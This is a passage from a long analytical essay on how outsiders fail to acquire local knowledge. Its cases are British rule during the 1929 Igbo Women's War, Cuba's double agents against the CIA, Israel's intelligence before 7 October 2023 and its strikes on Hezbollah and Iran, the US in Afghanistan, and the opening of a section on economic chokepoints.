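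But better informants might not have helped much. One elderly chief said he had never seen women behave in this way, and other African men said the same. These men spoke the language and lived in the same villages, so Lugard's assumption that a chief must know of any discontent would have been doubtful even if the chiefs had been legitimate.

Even afterwards, the government could not find out how the women had organised. Its second commission of inquiry heard 485 witnesses, many through interpreters, but women who had just come under fire had no obvious reason to explain their methods. The newspaper *West Africa* commented that the machinery that had spread the news was "still practically unknown".

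### Inquiry and reform

In January 1930, a first commission of two officials cleared everyone responsible for the shootings. A second commission had six members, including two African barristers. It found that the main cause of the war was the belief that the government would tax women, which it traced to the concealment of 1926. It also blamed discontent with the Native Courts. A member of Parliament cited its finding that the firing at Utu Etim Ekpo was unjustified (Hansard, 1930). The government punished no officer, but the colonial secretary called it "injudicious and premature" to tax a people whose society nobody had studied closely.

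Officials now set out to study who held authority in particular communities, and by the end of 1934 they had written 199 reports. Miss M. Green also began her own research on the Igbo generally, and Mrs Leith-Ross began hers, mainly on Igbo women. Most of the official investigators, including Meek, still lacked a command of the local languages.

The government replaced the warrant chiefs' courts with smaller ones whose judges were chosen by the communities. Warri went from 52 courts to 250. In parts of Owerri every family head could sit as a judge, and sometimes a hundred or more turned up. One Calabar clan decided that a court should not be a market, and had its villages send judges in turn. Clerks lost much of their influence because many courts had them write only a short summary at the end of each case.

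Some communities that had needed police to make them pay now delivered the whole tax within weeks or days. The government also cut the tax in parts of Owerri in 1934, which must have made it easier to collect. Perham thought the reforms a good model for similar societies, but she got her information mainly from officials and admitted she might have viewed the subject too much from their side. A few communities complained that the new courts were as corrupt as the old ones. Some women joined the Native Courts, but Perham wrote that officials still knew too little about women's organisations to give them a regular place in the system.

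### Was ignorance the cause?

One reading is that the British failed because they did not understand the people they governed. An encyclopedia entry, *Dual Mandate, Africa*, calls indirect rule among the Igbo "a total failure" because the appointed chiefs had no legitimacy. The American Historical Association's *Riot or Rebellion?* quotes the Ghanaian historian Adu Boahen, who instead emphasizes the government's actions. He blames direct taxation, the new courts and the warrant chiefs, and insists on calling the events a rebellion rather than a riot.

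Boahen's view fits much of the evidence. The government had known since 1922 that the chiefs were unpopular, and its own envoy had heard how much people opposed the tax. It went ahead with the tax and hired more police. Some of the grievances were also economic, and more anthropological research would not have raised the price of palm oil. The women at Opobo wanted the government to stop taxing men too, and complained that European firms were pushing them out of trade.

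Officials' ignorance does help to explain where and when the revolt began. Onitsha province also had warrant chiefs, a tax on men and a trade in palm products, but the fighting stayed in Owerri and Calabar, where officials had ordered the new counts. This comparison is only suggestive, because the army may have stopped the protest before it could reach Onitsha. The officials had not foreseen how women would interpret a question about goats. The count was an attempt to acquire local knowledge, and it did more damage than the confused tax lists had done.

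Britain kept the territory despite its ignorance and bad policy. Soldiers could break up a crowd without knowing how it had assembled, and many of the women were not trying to expel the British. At Ahoada they burned the court but put a guard on the district officer, saying they had no complaint against the government. At Owerrinta, however, others wanted all white men to leave and planned to pull up the railway. Because no rival could replace it, the government could make a disastrous mistake, spend several years finding out why, and try again. The women of Opobo and Utu Etim Ekpo suffered most of the harm.

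Ruling so cheaply may have done longer-lasting harm. Across 33 former African colonies, Richens found that those with fewer administrators per head grew more slowly after independence, especially where political authority had been decentralised before colonial rule. He suggests that indirect rule intensified competition for land and power. A correlation across countries does not show what happened in Igbo villages, but the theory fits a system in which a warrant made one man a judge over his neighbours.

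Britain governed Nigeria until 1 October 1960. In the 1930s Perham expected unity to grow slowly from below, as the village and clan councils joined together. Instead, nationalist parties led by Western-educated townspeople took over the central government. In 1961 she conceded that Lugard and his successors had given too little thought to these townspeople.

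## Recruited agents: the CIA in Cuba and Israel in Gaza, Lebanon and Iran

British officials in south-eastern Nigeria misunderstood people who mostly weren't trying to deceive them. A foreign intelligence service usually faces opponents who employ professionals to deceive it. The CIA had money and skill, but for about 25 years most of its Cuban agents seem to have been under Cuba's control. Israel's services found and killed the leaders of Hezbollah and Iran, yet they failed to foresee an invasion from Gaza, a strip about 40 kilometres long on Israel's border.

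### Cuba's double agents

Fidel Castro took power in Cuba in 1959, and in April 1961 his army defeated a force of exiles that the CIA had landed at the Bay of Pigs. The two countries had broken off relations by then, and the United States had no diplomats of its own in Havana until 1977. The CIA could observe little of Cuba directly, so it depended on Cubans it recruited, some while they were travelling abroad.

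On 6 June 1987 Major Florentino Aspillaga, who had worked in Cuban intelligence for about 25 years, defected to American diplomats in Vienna. According to Anderson and Van Atta's newspaper column *CIA, Cubans in Looking-Glass War*, he told the CIA that nearly every spy it had recruited in Cuba since the Bay of Pigs was a double agent who pretended to work for the CIA while serving Cuba. *Castro's Secrets* (Coffey, 2012), a review of the retired CIA analyst Brian Latell's book of the same name, puts the number of double agents at more than four dozen.

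Aspillaga was himself an informant, and the CIA had to judge whether his story was true. A former American counterintelligence official told the Miami Herald that Aspillaga sounded "more like a cop" than a major intelligence officer and might be misleading the United States. Latell didn't share these doubts, but Kirkus Reviews noted that many of the claims in Latell's book depend on Aspillaga's credibility.

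Cuba soon confirmed part of the story. On 6 July its state television began a six-part series on the CIA, which the Los Angeles Times' *Duped CIA, 'Double Agents' Claim* describes. The footage showed American diplomats wandering in woods outside Havana, apparently unaware of the camera. Ten Cubans then told a press conference how they had fooled the CIA. One said it had given him a medal. Cuba alleged that 151 people who had worked at the American mission over the previous ten years were spies.

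The Cuban government had reasons to exaggerate, and American officials said it wanted to distract from a recent defection. The ten also accused the CIA of spreading dengue fever, but their only evidence was that their CIA contacts had asked about health conditions in Cuba. The claim about "nearly every spy" therefore depends mainly on Aspillaga's word, but the film makes it hard to doubt that Cuba ran a large deception.

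### Why the CIA believed them

Some of the agents had been loyal to Castro from the start, and Cuban officers caught others and turned them. All ten at the press conference said they had worked for Cuban intelligence before they met the CIA. Coffey quotes a Cuban defector who recalled that when his service learned who a CIA officer was interested in, "we'd beat them to the punch".

Paying agents gave the CIA less control over them than it expected. One of the ten complained that it "thinks everyone has a price", while another defector said that 95 per cent of Cuba's own agents worked for nothing. The East India Company could keep a munshi fairly honest with the prospect of a long career, but that does not work on someone who takes the salary and believes in the other side.

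The CIA also underrated its opponent. Spyscape's *How Cuban spies became world class intelligence traffickers* quotes Latell as saying that Americans regarded the Cubans as "bush-league amateurs" until the summer of 1987. The CIA thought most of these agents were on its side, so, unlike the commander with the biased chief, it had little reason to discount what they told it.

More informants would not have helped the CIA, because Cuba's double agents could agree on a story before they met its officers. If one office in Havana prepared five agents' reports, all five together would be worth no more than one. Their agreement would deserve a good deal of trust only if the agents were recruited independently. If each then had a one in ten chance of being false, the chance that all five were false would be one in 100,000. Cortés, by contrast, could question his prisoners separately.

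### What the deception cost

False reports from the double agents reached Presidents Ford, Carter and Reagan, according to Anderson and Van Atta, whose sources said the CIA would have to re-evaluate its whole view of Castro.

The agents also learned what the CIA wanted. According to Latell, a double agent who was supposed to murder Castro and lead a coup asked in 1963 for proof that senior people in Washington supported him. The CIA sent Desmond FitzGerald, who ran its Cuban operations and was a friend of the president's brother. Lee worries that an outsider gives itself away through hundreds of small questions, but this one meeting confirmed to Castro that the American government was trying to kill him.

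Coffey thinks Latell never works out what the contest meant for the two countries. Castro stayed in power despite American hostility, partly because of good counterintelligence, although most police states protect themselves in this way. But his attempts to spread revolution through Latin America in the 1960s failed, and the CIA helped to defeat an uprising in Venezuela and to capture the guerrilla leader Che Guevara. In both cases the CIA was helping a government that had its own soldiers and police. In Cuba it had no such partner, nor a local ally with an army, as its teams would have in Afghanistan in 2001.

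So the CIA neither seized nor ruled Cuba, and it is hard to name anything important there that its agents enabled it to prevent. Cuba had losses too. Aspillaga said he could name 350 Cuban agents abroad, and Castro called some of them home.

### The plan from Gaza

Israel had long experience of Gaza. Its troops occupied the territory from 1967 to 2005, and its cameras and listening posts still covered it. But at 6:29 a.m. on 7 October 2023, fighters led by Hamas, the Islamist group that controlled Gaza, began crossing into Israel. About 5,500 came through 114 breaches in the border fence, according to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures*. They killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages, and the war that followed killed tens of thousands of Palestinians.

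No state commission has investigated the failure, because Benjamin Netanyahu, prime minister at the time, opposed one. On 25 November 2026 a newly elected parliament voted 65 to 50 to give preliminary approval to a bill that would create one, but the bill needs three more readings, according to Al-Monitor's *Israeli lawmakers advance October 7 inquiry opposed by Netanyahu* (2026). The evidence so far comes from journalists and from inquiries by the army and the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, into their own conduct. These inquiries contain more information about officers than about ministers.

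Israel already had the attack plan, which it called Jericho Wall. Military intelligence obtained an outline in 2018 and a detailed version in May 2022. Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'*, which draws on testimony to an army review panel, reports that most senior officers thought Hamas was using the plan to build up its forces and did not mean to carry it out soon. The army's operations staff discussed it only twice in 2022. That November, a document from Southern Command, which was responsible for the Gaza border, devoted about one page in sixty to the idea and called it a "raid". Even the command's most extreme scenario had only six to eight crossing points and several dozen attackers.

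Some senior officers who read the plan in the year before the attack did not know that Israel had found the core of it in 2018. Herzi Halevi, who became the army's chief of staff in January 2023, first heard of it after the attack. Ynet reported that Netanyahu heard of it in 2018, although *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October* (Jones and Pinfold, 2025) had found no evidence that political leaders knew.

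A few junior soldiers read the signs correctly. Young women doing their military service watched Gaza on surveillance screens, and that summer they reported Hamas fighters practising attacks on mock-ups of tanks and border posts. The senior intelligence officer at Southern Command called the reports alarmist. A sergeant in the army's signals intelligence unit, known only as V., saw that the training matched the plan. IDA, an American defence research institute, quotes V.'s email to senior officers: "It is no longer a plan only on paper".

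Shortly before the attack, the Shin Bet noticed people in Gaza activating a number of SIM cards, but dismissed the sign because something very similar had happened a year earlier, according to Michigan Public (2025). At 4:30 a.m. the service's chief briefed deputies on the worrying signs, and a team went south, but it was far too small.

The earlier false alarm did make the SIM cards weaker evidence. How likely an analyst should then have thought an attack was depends on what he believed beforehand. Suppose the cards always become active before an attack, but also on five harmless nights a year. An analyst who first put the chance of an attack that night at one in 1,000 should raise it to about 7 per cent. One who started at one in 100 should raise it to about 42 per cent. Even 7 per cent would justify waking every soldier on the border, so the Shin Bet's reasoning was poor even allowing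 for the false alarm.

Analysts started from a low figure because they believed Hamas did not want war. Hamas encouraged this belief by publicly seeking a ceasefire while it prepared, according to the army inquiry summarised in Ynet's *How Hamas outsmarted Israel*. Jones and Pinfold put more of the blame on Netanyahu's office, because its policy assumed that Hamas was under control and the intelligence agencies adopted its assumptions. In the weeks before the attack, the army set up "red teams" to challenge the consensus, but at the end of September they reported that Yahya Sinwar, the Hamas leader in Gaza, was acting pragmatically and not seeking escalation.

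### Hezbollah and Iran

A year later the same services looked almost all-knowing. In September 2024 thousands of pagers, and then walkie-talkies, exploded across Lebanon. Israel had sabotaged them before they reached Hezbollah, the Iran-backed armed group. The explosions wounded bystanders as well as members. About a week later Israel killed several of the group's senior leaders, including its head, Hassan Nasrallah. Some observers had expected Hezbollah to fire 3,000 rockets a day in a full war, but Jones and Pinfold describe its actual response as piecemeal and fragmented.

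On 13 June 2025 Israeli strikes killed the chief of staff of Iran's armed forces and the commander of its Revolutionary Guards within a few hours. On 28 February 2026, in the first hour of a joint Israeli-US war against Iran, a strike on a meeting in Tehran killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader since 1989. Al-Monitor's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026) describes the death of Ali Larijani, the security chief, as probably the biggest loss after Khamenei's.

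### Finding a target and judging an intention

Long preparation does not seem enough to explain these successes. Two former officers of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, said on American television that the pager operation took a decade. But Israel had watched Gaza for longer than that, and had known of Hamas's attack plan for five years, when the attack surprised it. It had focused most of its effort there on Hamas's rockets, which it thought were the main threat.

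Israel also had independent sources in Gaza. A captured plan, surveillance screens and a batch of SIM cards all pointed to an attack, and unlike the reports from the CIA's agents in Cuba, they did not all come from one office. Israel may have lacked human sources, which Jones and Pinfold note are the traditional way to learn what an opponent intends. They add that Israel had come to rely more on intercepts and other technical means. Whether it had any agents in Gaza at the time is not public. Israel has also published little about how it found Nasrallah or the Iranian commanders, so outsiders cannot say how many sources it needed.

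The kind of question seems to matter more. The question of where Nasrallah would be on a particular evening had a definite answer, which a camera, an intercept or a bodyguard might supply. The answer was also easy to test, because a strike would soon show whether it was right. The public record of such intelligence looks better than it is, however, because governments rarely announce that they have struck a place where the target wasn't.

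Whether Hamas would attack was a different sort of question, because for a long time Hamas had not decided. Israeli investigators later concluded that it came close to carrying out the plan at least twice, in the spring holidays of 2022 and 2023. Even a perfectly placed agent who warned of either date would have seemed wrong when no attack came, and Israel would have given the next warning less weight. Raad Saad, who wrote the plan, argued against using it because he expected Israel to destroy Gaza in response. Sinwar removed him from his post. An agent close to Saad could have truthfully reported that the plan's author opposed using it, and Hamas would still have attacked.

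Some reports are also harder to accept than others. A general who accepts that Nasrallah is in a certain building gets a target the government already wants. Accepting V.'s email would have meant telling the government that its policy towards Gaza had failed, and moving soldiers there from other fronts.

Israel could, however, have defended the border without knowing Sinwar's intentions, by guarding against what Hamas was visibly able to do. Bostrom had this kind of plan in mind, one that works without the missing fact. It is expensive because soldiers have to be stationed there every day, even when no attack comes. According to people familiar with the army's review, Southern Command might have asked for more troops if its commanders had known how long Hamas had been developing its plan.

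### Power after the killings

In March 2026 President Trump said the campaign against Iran had achieved "regime change". By then Iran had chosen Khamenei's son Mojtaba to succeed him, a week after the strike. It kept replacing dead commanders and fighting until the two sides announced a deal in June. Mojtaba Khamenei was injured in the strike and has still not appeared in public. He avoids even recordings and governs through written messages and deputies. Hafezi and McDowall (2026), in *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability*, wrote in July that his whereabouts were a mystery to Iranians as well as foreigners. His injuries may partly explain his absence, but he also has good reason to avoid meetings, since his father was killed at one.

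He is nevertheless consolidating power, and the people rising with him are hardliners, according to *Tehran Games* (Azizi, 2026). In August he put Mohsen Rezaei, who commanded the Revolutionary Guards in the 1980s, in charge of national security. On 30 November Rezaei said the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the Gulf's oil, would stay closed until the United States, which was still blockading Iran's ports, accepted seven conditions. Knowing where the old leaders were had let Israel and the United States remove them, but it gave the two countries no influence over who succeeded those leaders.

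In Lebanon the killings did change the balance of power. Hezbollah fired on Israel again in March 2026, two days after the Iran war began, and Israel invaded and occupied part of the south. Israeli strikes had killed more than 4,000 people in Lebanon by late June, when the Lebanese government signed an agreement tying Israel's withdrawal to Hezbollah's disarmament. Hezbollah's new leader rejected the agreement, according to Naharnet's *Lebanon's deal with Israel requires Hezbollah to disarm. That might be difficult* (2026).

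The government went further on 1 December, when it sent to court the case of 13 people accused of smuggling explosives for Hezbollah. The group called this "high treason", and its supporters blocked roads in Beirut (al Kerdi, Waked and Bassam, 2026, *Anti-government protesters gather across Lebanon in 'day of rage' called by Hezbollah*). In 2008 an attempt to ban Hezbollah's military communications network led to a brief civil conflict, so challenging the group again took some confidence, part of which probably came from Israel's successes. But disarming Hezbollah depends on Lebanese ministers, judges and soldiers, and one of the group's senior officials told the crowd that the government would not manage it.

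Israel killed Sinwar in October 2024 and Saad about a month after the Gaza war ended. In July 2026 Hamas agreed to hand its weapons to a Palestinian governing committee, but an Israeli source said the terms did not meet Israel's demands. In November an official of the Board of Peace, which oversees the American-backed peace plan, told The Jerusalem Post that disarmament had not begun and that Israelis should ask their government why.

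On 29 November Israel's security cabinet approved a limited deployment of a multinational force whose main task is to disarm Hamas. The Palestinian committee is supposed to run daily affairs, and the Palestinian Authority, which governs parts of the West Bank, may take over after completing reforms. Malvisi (2026), in *Who will really govern Gaza as Israel clears limited multinational force?*, notes that Israel did not say when the troops would arrive.

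## Afghanistan, 2001–2021: taking the capital and losing the country

The United States went further in Afghanistan than in Iran. It drove out a whole government and then supported its replacement for almost twenty years. The Taliban, a mainly Pashtun Islamist movement, had ruled most of the country since 1996 and were sheltering al-Qaeda when it attacked New York and Washington on 11 September 2001. They lost Kabul, the capital, that November and retook it on 15 August 2021.

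### The autumn of 2001

A CIA team reached Afghanistan within 15 days of the September 11 attacks and joined the Northern Alliance, a loose coalition of militias already at war with the Taliban. HistoryNet reports that the team's leader, Gary Schroen, gave the Alliance $500,000 on the night he arrived. The Americans offered about 400 aircraft, with special forces soldiers to direct the strikes. According to the CIA's *On the Front Lines*, more than 100 of its officers and about 300 special forces soldiers worked with Afghan fighters over the following weeks. Human Rights Watch found that the Americans brought in millions of dollars in cash, along with weapons and radios.

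According to a timeline by the writer Toby Harnden, the northern city of Mazar-i-Sharif fell on 9 November, and Kabul and Herat fell on 12 November, about seven weeks after the first team landed. The Taliban government was gone by early December.

Alliance commanders knew the ground and often knew the men they were fighting. In The Christian Science Monitor's *A view from behind the lines in the US air war*, published that December, an American operative recalled a commander who would call the Taliban after an air strike to ask whether they were still there. The Taliban boasted that the bombs had landed 200 metres to the south. The operative radioed the correction to American planners, and nobody answered the commander's call after the next strike. The story comes from one unnamed man and may be embellished, but it describes learning on demand under ideal conditions. The commander wanted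 the bombs to hit as much as the Americans did, and the next strike showed whether the information was right.

The CIA, however, says it had already cultivated the Alliance for several years and built networks of sources in Afghanistan over two decades. The agency has an interest in saying so, but Schroen's career supports the claim. He spoke Pashto and Dari, the country's two main languages, and had run the CIA's station in neighbouring Pakistan. According to a press account archived as *The Politics of Oil*, he had made several secret trips from there to meet Alliance leaders, normally bringing $200,000 in cash. The speed of the campaign is therefore weak evidence that an outsider can learn a country from scratch in seven weeks.

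The Alliance also had its own plans. Washington told the special forces detachment travelling with the Alliance not to let it capture Kabul, which Defense Media Network compares to "spitting into a tornado". A dozen or so Americans could call in aircraft for an Afghan army, but they could hardly stop it from walking into an undefended capital. The United States had succeeded in having Kabul taken, but its intermediaries had decided who would hold the city afterwards.

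### Governing through strongmen

Ryan Crocker, who reopened the American embassy in early 2002, recalled that the interim president, Hamid Karzai, had no army, police or civil service. The people who could get orders obeyed in the provinces were mostly commanders with armed followers, and the United States had just given many of them money and weapons.

The fullest account of what followed is *What We Need to Learn* (2021), by the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), an office Congress created to audit the spending. The report draws on 13 years of audits and more than 760 interviews. It found that American officials set up Western-style ministries and filled them with the heads of existing patronage networks, expecting them to behave like ministers. The appointees instead used their posts to enrich their allies. Some had been so unpopular in the 1990s that crowds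 applauded when the Taliban removed them. Like the chiefs Britain appointed in Nigeria, they now had a foreign power's backing and so had less need for their neighbours' consent.

In the southern province of Uruzgan, a strongman named Matiullah Khan had a private army that earned millions of dollars by guarding NATO's supply convoys. *Support for Combattants*, a 2011 working paper, says he had essentially captured the local government. He fought alongside American and Australian special forces against the Taliban, but there were persistent allegations that he also colluded with the Taliban, since a dangerous road kept up the demand for guards.

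SIGAR found the same arrangement on a larger scale, with private security firms passing a substantial share of their contract money to insurgents so that they would leave convoys and building sites alone. An American officer could easily check whether the trucks had arrived, but could not easily find out why nobody had attacked them. Because the Americans relied on local guards instead of learning about the road themselves, they did not learn that their money was going to the insurgents.

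Officials who did ask questions usually had to rely on the same partners for answers. One told SIGAR that his team was "played all the time by the Afghans". Development projects sometimes favoured one local faction without the Americans realising it, which gave the losing faction a reason to side with the insurgents. A former governor of four provinces said that in most districts the government and its allies never heard what people's real problems were. They made assumptions, sent in soldiers and officials, and expected security to follow.

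### A new staff every year

Most Americans, military and civilian, served in Afghanistan for less than a year. By the time they understood their surroundings and had made useful contacts, they were preparing to leave. SIGAR calls the resulting loss of knowledge an "annual lobotomy". In 2013 newcomers at the command that equipped the Afghan army bought $195.2 million worth of cargo trucks, unaware that their predecessors had already placed an identical order.

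The commander in the economists' example could take decisions back from the chief as he learned more. Staff who are replaced every year never learn enough to do that, while their local partners stay and become experienced at dealing with Americans.

The United States also ran short of people who knew how to do their jobs. Some police advisers were helicopter pilots, and a few watched television dramas such as *NCIS* to learn about policing. In 2009 the army gave chemical warfare units four weeks of PowerPoint lessons and turned them into civil affairs teams, which were supposed to plan building projects with villagers. Some of the teams' proposals mentioned "sheikhs", a sign that they had copied the text from proposals written in Iraq.

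American planners could have avoided some mistakes without a better network of local informants. They designed schools with roofs so heavy that builders needed a crane, in mountains that no crane could reach. They put other buildings on riverbeds and steep slopes that any topographic map would have shown.

In other cases officials had the information but were unwilling to use it. Between 2003 and 2015 the United States spent more than $1 billion on Afghan justice, about 90 per cent of it on formal courts. Afghans settled an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of their civil disputes outside those courts, usually before elders. In Marjah, a farming area in Helmand province, the new court officials heard five cases in the first year after American troops drove out the Taliban in 2010. Taliban judges were quick and followed rules that people already knew. Foreign legal experts had pointed out the problem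 by 2007, and the State Department acknowledged it in 2009. But Barnett Rubin, one of its senior advisers, told SIGAR that competing with the Taliban's judges "would have meant allowing sharia", or Islamic law, which was politically impossible in Washington.

SIGAR's evidence is slanted because the office exists to find waste and its witnesses were explaining a failing war with hindsight. It was more comfortable for them to say that nobody had told them about a problem than to admit they had known. SIGAR seems aware of this, and suggests that blaming the mistakes on missing information may be too charitable.

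It is also unclear whether anyone could have learned enough. An adviser to General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the foreign forces in 2009 and 2010, said the strategy required "a level of local knowledge that I don't have about my own hometown". SIGAR concluded that American staff, learning as they went, improvised about as well as anyone could have expected, and that the error was to believe improvisation would be enough. That judgment concerns rebuilding a state, which takes far more than holding a few cities, and it does not apply to the campaign of 2001.

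### Social scientists with the brigades

The US Army's most direct attempt to acquire local knowledge was the Human Terrain System, which sent civilian social scientists to advise combat units in Afghanistan and Iraq. Sims's *The Human Terrain System* (2015), a history based partly on interviews with former members, dates the first deployment to 7 February 2007, when a team of five joined a brigade of about 3,000 soldiers in Khost, on the Pakistani border. The team was to study the population, report to the brigade's planners, and keep its knowledge from being lost when one unit replaced another. The programme grew to 31 teams of five to nine people.

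Sims describes a British patrol in Helmand in the spring of 2011 that a team member, Ryan Evans, had joined. The patrol was crossing a wheat field because insurgents might have mined the paths. An Afghan man shouted angrily that the British had told farmers to grow wheat instead of opium poppies, and now the same soldiers were trampling it. A report of his complaint would help a brigade understand why people who had accepted the wheat programme might still resent the troops, but it would not make the paths any safer.

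Vanden Brook (2015), in *Army Kills Controversial Social Science Program*, puts the program's cost at at least $726 million, while Price (2017), in *Human Terrain at the Crossroads*, puts it at up to $800 million. Sims (2016), in *Academics in Foxholes*, calls it the largest investment in a single social science project in American government history. Even the higher figure is less than 0.1 per cent of the $837 billion that the United States spent on fighting in Afghanistan alone.

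Price, who defends the idea, concedes much of the case against the programme. It expanded before it had been properly tested, and contractors recruited many unsuitable people. Some members were accused of falsifying timesheets, and army investigators found some evidence of sexual harassment. The software meant to store the research was cumbersome and did not connect to the army's main systems. The teams' members also rotated, although Price thinks they still gave brigades some continuity. According to Sims, researchers struggled to produce reliable work quickly enough for units in combat, and to get brigade staff to act on detailed findings.

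Many brigade commanders nevertheless liked their teams. Davies, in *The Truth About Human Terrain Teams*, cites three sets of interviews, by West Point faculty and two defence research institutes, in which most commanders valued the teams. Price counts four such studies, and reports that commanders said the advice had reduced their use of force. Commanders could tell whether a briefing was interesting and helped them plan, but they usually had no independent way to check it, and they too went home after a year. The sociologist Paul Joseph concluded that the programme failed because it did not change the war's strategy.

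Anthropologists objected to the programme on ethical grounds, and the American Anthropological Association issued a formal statement against it. *Good Bye and Good Riddance to Human Terrain System* (2015), a post on the anthropology blog Savage Minds, also called the quality of its work "pretty lousy". Much of the teams' output was secret or restricted, which encouraged critics to call it spying. The ethical problem was probably also a practical one, because a villager talking to a civilian who had arrived with an armed patrol could not know whether his answers would help somebody plan a well or a raid, and had good reason to be careful.

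The programme closed on 30 September 2014. The army said it no longer needed the teams because its ground forces were leaving, according to Inside Higher Ed.

### What villagers would tell a foreigner

Political scientists had more success collecting opinions in dangerous places. For *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime* (Lyall, Blair and Imai, 2013), an Afghan polling firm interviewed 2,754 men in 204 villages across five mainly Pashtun provinces over 17 days in early 2011. The firm hired its interviewers locally and negotiated access with elders, militia commanders and Taliban leaders. It surveyed all but four of the chosen villages, though a roadside bomb wounded one of its managers.

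The study used an endorsement experiment to measure support for the Taliban without making anyone declare a side. Asking a man outright would have been dangerous and probably useless, especially as about three other people were usually listening. The researchers chose four reforms, such as improving the prisons, that both the Taliban and ISAF, the NATO-led foreign force, had publicly supported. They divided the men at random into three groups. One group heard only the proposal, another heard that the Taliban had proposed it, and the third heard that foreign forces had. If men liked the same proposal more when it came from the Taliban, the difference measured support for the Taliban.

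The men also reported whether either side had injured them or their families or damaged their property in the past year. Men whom ISAF had harmed supported ISAF less and the Taliban more. Harm by the Taliban reduced support for the Taliban only a little and barely increased support for ISAF. In the 2011 working paper, ISAF's violence helped the Taliban more than the Taliban's violence helped ISAF. The difference was 0.42 of a standard deviation in the men's views on reform, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.81, so its size is quite uncertain. *Afghan civilians are much more tolerant of harm from the Taliban* (2014), the researchers' summary, adds that by the UN's count the Taliban had caused at least 80 per cent of civilian casualties since 2008.

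An outsider's errors therefore damage it more than the same errors damage a local opponent. Some of the damage may have been reversible. Men whom ISAF had harmed and then approached, typically with a payment of about $2,500, were 0.91 standard deviations less pro-Taliban than men it had harmed and ignored. But Hanson notes in *Hearts and Minds in Afghanistan* that only 16 per cent of those harmed said anyone had approached them. Hanson's main caution is that the researchers assigned the endorsements at random, but not the harm or the payments. Men may have blamed whichever side they already disliked, and ISAF may have paid people who were friendlier to begin with.

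Ordinary aid did not seem to increase support for ISAF, since men who had received it were no more favourable to ISAF than men who had not. A later randomised trial in Kandahar had a similar result. In *Can Economic Assistance Shape Combatant Support in Wartime?*, Lyall, Zhou and Imai report that they offered vocational training or cash to 2,597 young people, and that the training had little effect on which side they supported.

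Lyall, Shiraito and Imai's *Coethnic Bias and Wartime Informing* (2015) deals with the outsider's problem more directly, by examining who would be willing to inform. In 2010 ISAF and the Afghan forces launched Guardians of Peace, a campaign that invited people to report insurgents by telephone or at a nearby base and paid for useful tips. They advertised it on television, on billboards and in comic books. In late 2011, interviewers for the study questioned 2,700 Pashtun and Tajik men in 100 villages, and 71 per cent of the men owned a mobile phone. Pashtuns make up about 40 per cent of Afghans and Tajiks about 20 per cent. Each man heard a description of the programme from one of three endorsers, chosen at random: an ISAF spokesman, a Pashtun police official or a Tajik one.

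Both groups responded better to an official of their own ethnicity, though the effect was modest among Pashtuns and large among Tajiks. Among Tajiks who had suffered harm, the estimated chance of informing was about 5 per cent with a Pashtun endorser and about 20 per cent with a Tajik one. When the endorser was the ISAF spokesman, the median Pashtun said he would not take part and the median Tajik said he was unlikely to, though Tajiks had the most reason to fear the Taliban's return.

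Other factors that outsiders expected to matter had little visible effect. Men in villages under Taliban control were no less willing to inform than others, and the poorest men, who should have wanted the reward most, were less willing than men with middle incomes. These comparisons are only correlations, unlike the comparison between endorsers. The survey measured what men said they would do, because the records of actual tips are secret. It could not show how many tips were true, and an anonymous line that pays for information also gives a man with a grudge an easy way to denounce his neighbour.

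ISAF needed a local person to ask its questions, and it could choose that person well only if it already knew which divisions mattered in a village. The researchers learned a great deal through local interviewers, but they wanted averages over 2,700 men, which a few lies or refusals barely change. A patrol that wants to know who buried the bomb outside one village may depend on a single answer.

### Why the government fell

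Zakaria (2022) points out in *Kabul fell one year ago. Here are the lessons we should learn* that SIGAR published its lessons on 16 August 2021, the day after the Afghan government collapsed. SIGAR had finished writing them while the government was still in place, so they describe the weaknesses but don't explain the final weeks.

President Biden blamed the collapse on a lack of will, saying in a speech that week that the Afghan army had given way, "sometimes without trying to fight" (quoted in Task & Purpose's *Indecision, ignorance, and incompetence*). That was true of some units in 2021, but it is a poor description of a war in which at least 66,000 Afghan soldiers and police died, more than eighteen for every American or allied soldier. An Afghan refugee from Marjah had expressed a different view in 2017, telling a former US Marine, "You created these conditions for us".

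The withdrawal agreement helps to explain why Afghan forces lost the will to fight when they did. In February 2020 the United States agreed with the Taliban to withdraw its troops, without the Afghan government being a party to the deal. Afghan forces had come to depend on those troops. The United States had given a largely illiterate army advanced weapons and vehicles, and foreign advisers often did the difficult work themselves rather than see it done badly or not at all. A soldier who expected to lose this help had reason to make his own terms with the Taliban before his neighbours did.

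But the Taliban were strong long before the agreement. In September 2010, during the surge that took American troop numbers to nearly 100,000, ISAF rated nine of the 21 districts in the first survey as under Taliban control and another nine as contested. Those districts were in mainly Pashtun provinces, so the ratings overstate the Taliban's hold on the whole country.

The Taliban survived partly because they had sanctuary in Pakistan. Their leaders could live there, and fighters crossed back into Afghanistan through border provinces such as Khost. Even detailed knowledge of Afghan villages would not have closed that border.

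Corruption is more closely connected to local knowledge. SIGAR warned in 2015 that more than $300 million a year was going to salaries for soldiers and police who did not exist, because corrupt officers had padded the rolls and the Americans had too few staff to check attendance. Neither Kabul nor Washington could be sure how large the army was. The United States had also chosen strongmen as partners when it knew least about the country. These men drove people away from the government, and by the time American officials understood this, they depended on the strongmen.

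The evidence does not allow a confident ranking of these causes, and most of them reinforced one another. The agreement probably determined when the government fell, while corruption and dependence left it unable to survive alone. Ignorance contributed to both, but so did choices officials made knowing the risks.

Unlike the British in south-eastern Nigeria, the Americans and their partners faced an organised rival. People whom the Afghan government had wronged could turn to the Taliban, who ran courts that villagers would use and who intended to stay in the country.

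## Payment networks and other economic chokepoints

In Afghanistan the United States held the capital and sent soldiers into the villages. Against Russia, and for many years against Iran, it has relied mainly on cutting banks and companies off from services that the rest of the world uses. *Weaponized Interdependence*, a 2019 article by Farrell and Newman in International Security, explains how this works. It makes the best case that an outsider can hurt a whole country through a few well-documented chokepoints, without having anyone in its districts.

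### How networks give states power

A network consists of nodes, such as banks, and the ties between them. In most large networks a few nodes, the hubs, have far more ties than the rest. Farrell and Newman give several reasons for this. Newcomers tend to connect to whoever is already well connected. Many services become more useful as more people join them. A central node also handles so much business that others want to stay close to it and learn from it. Hubs also make a network cheaper to build. Connecting each of 11,000 banks directly to all the others would take about 60 million lines, while connecting them through a central exchange would take only 11,000.

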